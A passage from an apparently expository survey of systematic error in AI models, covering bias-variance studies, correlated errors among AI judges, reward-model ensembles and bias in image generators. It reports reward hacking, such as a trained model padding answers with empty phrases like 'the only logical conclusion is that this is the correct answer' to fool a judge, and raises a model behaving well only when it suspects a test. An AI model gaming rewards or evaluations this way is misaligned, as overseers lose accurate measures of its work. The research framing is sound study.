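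They also show that a developer can learn more about the correct answer from the labels if the supervisors are themselves models and the developer knows exactly how each was trained. If there are at least three supervisors, and each one's errors are unrelated in a certain way to what students learn from the others, only one number remains unknown when choosing how much to trust each supervisor. Neither assumption can be checked without correct labels.

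A few correct labels help a great deal with that choice. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ correct labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most

$$\frac{v^2(m-1)}{n},$$

where $v^2$ is a bound on the average squared size of the correct labels. With five supervisors, $v^2=1$ and 400 correct labels, the bound is 0.01. But the weights add up to 1, so an error that every supervisor makes on an item remains in the combined label whatever the weights. Removing it takes correct labels that reveal the error itself, from someone or something that doesn't share it.

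## Measuring how much of a model's error is systematic

The share of a model's error that counts as systematic depends on what researchers average over. Some average over one model's repeated answers to the same question. Others average over several judges' ratings of the same answer, or compare the mistakes of models from different developers.

| What researchers repeat | What they hold fixed | Error that remains after averaging |
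|---|---|---|
| Answers from one model | The trained model and the question | The model's usual mistake on that question |
| Judges of one answer | The answer | The mistake that the judges share |
| Models from many developers | The question | The mistake that most models make |

### Repeated answers from one model

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. In research for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, they gave trained models the same tasks many times and split the errors into bias and variance. For a multiple-choice question, let $f$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the options in one attempt, and let $y$ put all the probability on the correct option. The average loss is then

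$$\mathbb{E}[-\log f(\text{correct})]=D_{KL}(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}(\bar f\,\|\,f)].$$

Here $\bar f$ is the model's typical answer, which the researchers compute by averaging each option's log-probability over all attempts and rescaling the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The researchers sum each term over all questions and report the variance as a share of the total error.

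Suppose a question has two options. One model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 in half of its attempts and 0.1 in the other half. Another model gives it 0.3 every time, and both have an average loss of 1.20. The second model's error is all bias. For the first model, $\bar f$ gives each option 0.5, so the bias is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The variance is the remaining 0.51, which makes the random share 42%.

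The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Newer models have since surpassed all of these. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. For each question they collected at least 30 answers, three with each of ten random sets of worked examples in the prompt. On SWE-bench, where a model fixes bugs in real software, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. They also asked questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

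On all of these tasks, the random share of error was larger for questions on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question by length. The longer half had a clearly larger random share than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long reasoning may be linked to erratic answers for a reason unrelated to the models. A long argument can make several of the answer options look plausible, while a short one may be able to support only one or two. The hot mess paper also reports that a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share of error for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which counts against the idea that long reasoning makes answers erratic. Unusually long reasoning may instead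 be a sign that a model is struggling.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven newer models and found no general link between reasoning length and coherence, but it measured a different kind of coherence, which is whether a model's probability estimates are consistent with each other. For example, if a model estimates a 40% chance of rain, a 50% chance that a match is cancelled if it rains, and a 10% chance that it is cancelled otherwise, its estimate of the overall chance of cancellation should be 26%. The two most consistent models reasoned the least. Within individual models, the correlation between reasoning length and the size of the inconsistency ranged from −0.22 to 0.25. Rewording the questions so that a model reasoned more did not change how consistent its estimates were.

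A model's estimates can be inconsistent with one another in the same way every time, so these results don't contradict Hägele and colleagues. They also show that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. When the researchers calculated the overall probability from a model's own component estimates, the result was closer to the truth than the model's direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases.

### Larger models and the random share

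On easy MMLU questions, random error made up a smaller share of total error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or grew with model size, though the trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was random. The researchers also cite a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

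RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. But those two settings are the survey, which measures impressions rather than errors, and the small imitation networks. The evidence from language models is the Qwen3 result, which is mixed.

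RobertM's main objection is that the random share doesn't show how large the error is. If a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, its error is almost entirely random, but this alone is no reason to think the model is safe. The random share can also rise while both parts of the error fall. If squared bias falls from 40 to 4 and variance falls from 40 to 16, the total error drops by three quarters while the random share rises from 50% to 80%.

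The researcher replied that such a model would still be preferable, because it wouldn't pursue an unwanted goal consistently across attempts. The team accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers, since it also suggests making few errors or sticking to a plan. They renamed the measure "error-incoherence" and toned down their blog post. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own causes and remedies.

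Even when most of a model's error is random, averaging can reduce the total only so far. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the bias did not change. If 60% of a model's squared error is variance, averaging 32 answers reduces the error to 42% of the original, and averaging more can't bring it below 40%. Averaging also can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

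The study also says little about errors that come from a bad proxy. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{model}}+\text{bias}_{\text{specification}}$$

One part of the systematic error is the average difference between the model's behaviour and its training objective. The other is the difference between the training objective and what the builders intended. A preference for long answers that a model learned from a flawed reward would belong to this second part. The researchers believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which have correct answers or tests to pass. They expect it to dominate wherever the training objective is poorly specified, because the variance and the first part should both shrink as models improve.

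Measuring bias also requires a known target. When the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure how much a model's replies varied, but not how far the typical reply was from a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different reply almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. If a model behaved well whenever it suspected a test, repeating the test would not reveal any bias.

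### Several judges of the same answer

Developers often try to reduce the errors of a reward model by averaging it with others. Suppose $J$ judges rate an answer, each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average rating is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

Averaging the scores of ten judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to 10% of a single judge's. If each pair of judges' errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 55%, about the same as 1.8 independent judges would, and adding more judges can never reduce it below 50%. The error that remains may vary from answer to answer, but it is systematic across judges because they share it.

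In the earlier best-of-100 example, the output that a single noisy judge selected had an average quality of 1.77, and the judge overrated it by an average of 1.77. Averaging the scores of ten such judges, whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, would raise the quality to 2.01 and cut the overestimate to 1.11. If their errors were independent, the figures would be 2.39 and 0.24.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges are worth about two independent votes. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which gives 2.18 votes by the formula above. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges answered "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

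### Reward model ensembles

In *Helping or Herding?*, an early large experiment, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether averaging reward models prevents a language model from exploiting them. They pretrained a small language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 summaries was best.

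This disagreement made averaging useful. On the Reddit summaries, the researchers used best-of-K to compare single reward models with groups of five. They measured how often the selected summary beat an ordinary one, as scored by a larger reward model.

| Reward used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

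The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors in that data. A separate language model that was not trained on it detected more cases in which further tuning made the outputs worse.

Some errors remained because every reward model in the group made them. When Eisenstein and colleagues tuned a chatbot to be helpful, about 50% of its answers were in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Tuning for better Reddit summaries doubled their length and led the model to copy more from the posts. When they rewarded factual consistency instead, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward models had learned mild preferences from their training data, and all of them extended those preferences in the same way to outputs unlike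 any in that data.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found the same thing with newer models in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. For the reward, they asked a language model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes", instead of checking the answers. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they trained with the correct answers.

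With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four models from different developers, including the one being trained. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because most of the judges accepted the same empty arguments.

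Showing the judge the correct answer for a small share of the problems worked much better. With answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few problems were enough. If an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on an ordinary problem, the reward rises by about 0.1. If a judge that has been shown the correct answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.0001, the reward is about −9, so one such problem in a hundred roughly cancels the gain from the other 99.

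Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of what these experiments found. Suppose a developer trains $n$ reward models by the same random procedure, averages them and finds the best possible tuned model for the average. As $n$ grows, that model's true quality approaches that of a model tuned on the procedure's mean reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If the errors average to zero for every answer, tuning on the mean reward gives the same quality as tuning on a perfect reward. If they don't, a larger ensemble only brings the tuned model closer to one tuned on a reward that still contains the shared errors.

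The theorem is little help in deciding how many reward models are enough, because the gap also depends on a constant that, in the worst case, grows exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.05, the researchers' upper limit for that constant is about $5\times10^{18}$. Real ensembles help at sizes far too small for the guarantee to apply, as the summary experiment showed.

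### What agreement between judges can't reveal

A developer might hope to find shared errors by looking for answers on which the judges disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this fails. Write the error of judge $j$ on an answer as $c+u_j$, where $c$ is the part that all judges share and $u_j$ is the judge's own part. If these parts are independent, the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement are

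$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement $D$ is the variance of the judges' ratings around their mean, and the shared error doesn't affect it. Suppose four judges have no shared error and individual errors with a variance of 4. Their expected disagreement is 3, and their average has an error variance of 1. Four other judges have a shared error with a variance of 2 and individual errors with a variance of 0.4. Their expected disagreement is only 0.3, but their average has an error variance of 2.1, so a developer who chose the group with less disagreement would get less accurate ratings.

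Ratings alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. The proof is that a change in an answer's true quality can exactly offset a change in the shared error, leaving the ratings unchanged. Li and Cai use the same substitution in their argument about supervisors' labels.

Afrin and Shihab therefore use outside measures of quality, such as a correctness test or a judge not on the panel. A single noisy measure is not enough. Suppose it equals the true quality plus an error $\eta$. The panel's apparent error is then $\bar e-\eta$, and its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)+\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$ if the two errors are independent. The noise enters every judge's apparent error, so it looks the same as an error that the judges share.

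With two outside measures, the developer can multiply the two apparent errors instead of squaring one of them:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\bar e-\eta_1)(\bar e-\eta_2)]=\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$$

The terms with $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ average to zero if the two measures' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. But if the first measure is a language model that makes the same mistakes as the panel, so that $\eta_1=c$, the shared error cancels in the first bracket. The product then averages to $\mathrm{Var}(u)/J$, which includes none of the shared error, even if the second measure is perfect.

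Good outside measures are hard to find where people most need them. Afrin and Shihab compared two language models from different families as outside judges. The judges' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so whether a panel looked good depended on which judge the researchers trusted. For mathematics, they could use the correct answers as one of the two measures. But with 80 pairs of answers, their statistical guarantee was too loose to rule anything out, and they estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

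Their panel of judges improved the answers somewhat. A very small language model produced 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and at least one was correct for 37% of the problems. Choosing by the average of five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a typical single judge. The researchers also tried five other ways of combining or choosing judges, including giving more weight to those with less correlated errors, but none did clearly better than the plain average.

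### Mistakes shared across developers

Models from different companies should make more independent errors, since each company chooses its own data and methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

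| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but only by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

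These figures probably overstate how much the models' own flaws have in common. Random choice is a low standard of comparison, because question writers include wrong options that would tempt independent test-takers too. Mistakes in the answer key could also partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy. Suppose 3% of the official answers are wrong and good models answer all of those questions correctly. Those questions would make up 7.5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but 30% for a model that scores 90%, and good models would agree on all of them.

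Shared mistakes distort comparisons when one model grades another. Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. It would get 80% of the questions right, the model it grades gets 60% right, and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, the judge's estimate of the model's accuracy is 60%, which is correct. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the estimate rises to 64%. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

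In a more practical test, the researchers had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Part of this difference is not error, because some applicants fitted the job badly and good recruiters would agree that they did.

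Comparing the models with human ratings can separate error from justified agreement. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. But this comparison relies on a single noisy outside measure, which Afrin and Shihab warn about. Even if the models' errors were independent, these differences would have a correlation of 0.5 if the human ratings had as much error as each model.

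Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by being right. Their measure is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would give the same answer if each drew it from its own probabilities. The other term, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree about 81% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.46.

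By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, however, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Grading can therefore be unfair even when no model grades its own answers.

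Goel and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a strong student learns from a weak supervisor's labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The student gained more when its mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. This fits the earlier finding that a student can't improve on its supervisor if it copies every label.

### Small shifts in image models

Image models provide the clearest evidence that a proxy can leave only a small systematic error. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained diffusion models on photographs of celebrities and of clothes, without prompts or guidance. They generated 10,000 images from each model and used a classifier to label attributes such as earrings or hair colour. They then measured how far training had changed each attribute's frequency by comparing these labels with the same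 classifier's labels for real photographs that the generator had not seen.

The attributes are divided into those that lie on a spectrum and those that an image more clearly has or lacks. The table gives the average size of the change in frequency, in percentage points, regardless of direction.

| Photographs | Clear-cut attributes | Attributes on a spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 0.71 | 3.25 |
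| Clothes | 0.98 | 4.73 |

Chance accounts for some of the difference between the generated images and the full set of real celebrity photographs. If 20% of images should have an attribute, a sample of 10,000 will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points. But Zhang and colleagues found that samples of 10,000 real photographs differed much less from the full set than the generated images did, so the models caused part of the difference.

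The larger figures for spectrum attributes may be due more to the classifier than to the images. Suppose the classifier gives each image a score, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the generator raises every score by 0.1. The share of images above the cut-off then rises by 4 percentage points if the cut-off is in the middle of the curve, but by only 0.6 if it is two standard deviations above the middle. Zhang and colleagues found that the cut-offs for spectrum attributes lay where many images had similar scores.

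Training method and model size also affected how much attribute frequencies changed. A generative adversarial network changed them more than the large diffusion model did, although their image quality scores were similar. A small diffusion model changed them much more than the large one did, although its image quality was only slightly worse. The measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether another training run would change each attribute's frequency in the same direction.

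Earlier studies of Stable Diffusion disagreed. One found that it exaggerated biases in its training data, while another attributed most of the difference to users' prompts being worded differently from the training captions. Zhang and colleagues avoided such complications by leaving out prompts and guidance, so their small figures measure the effect of training alone. An image generator used with prompts and strong guidance can depart much further from its training data.
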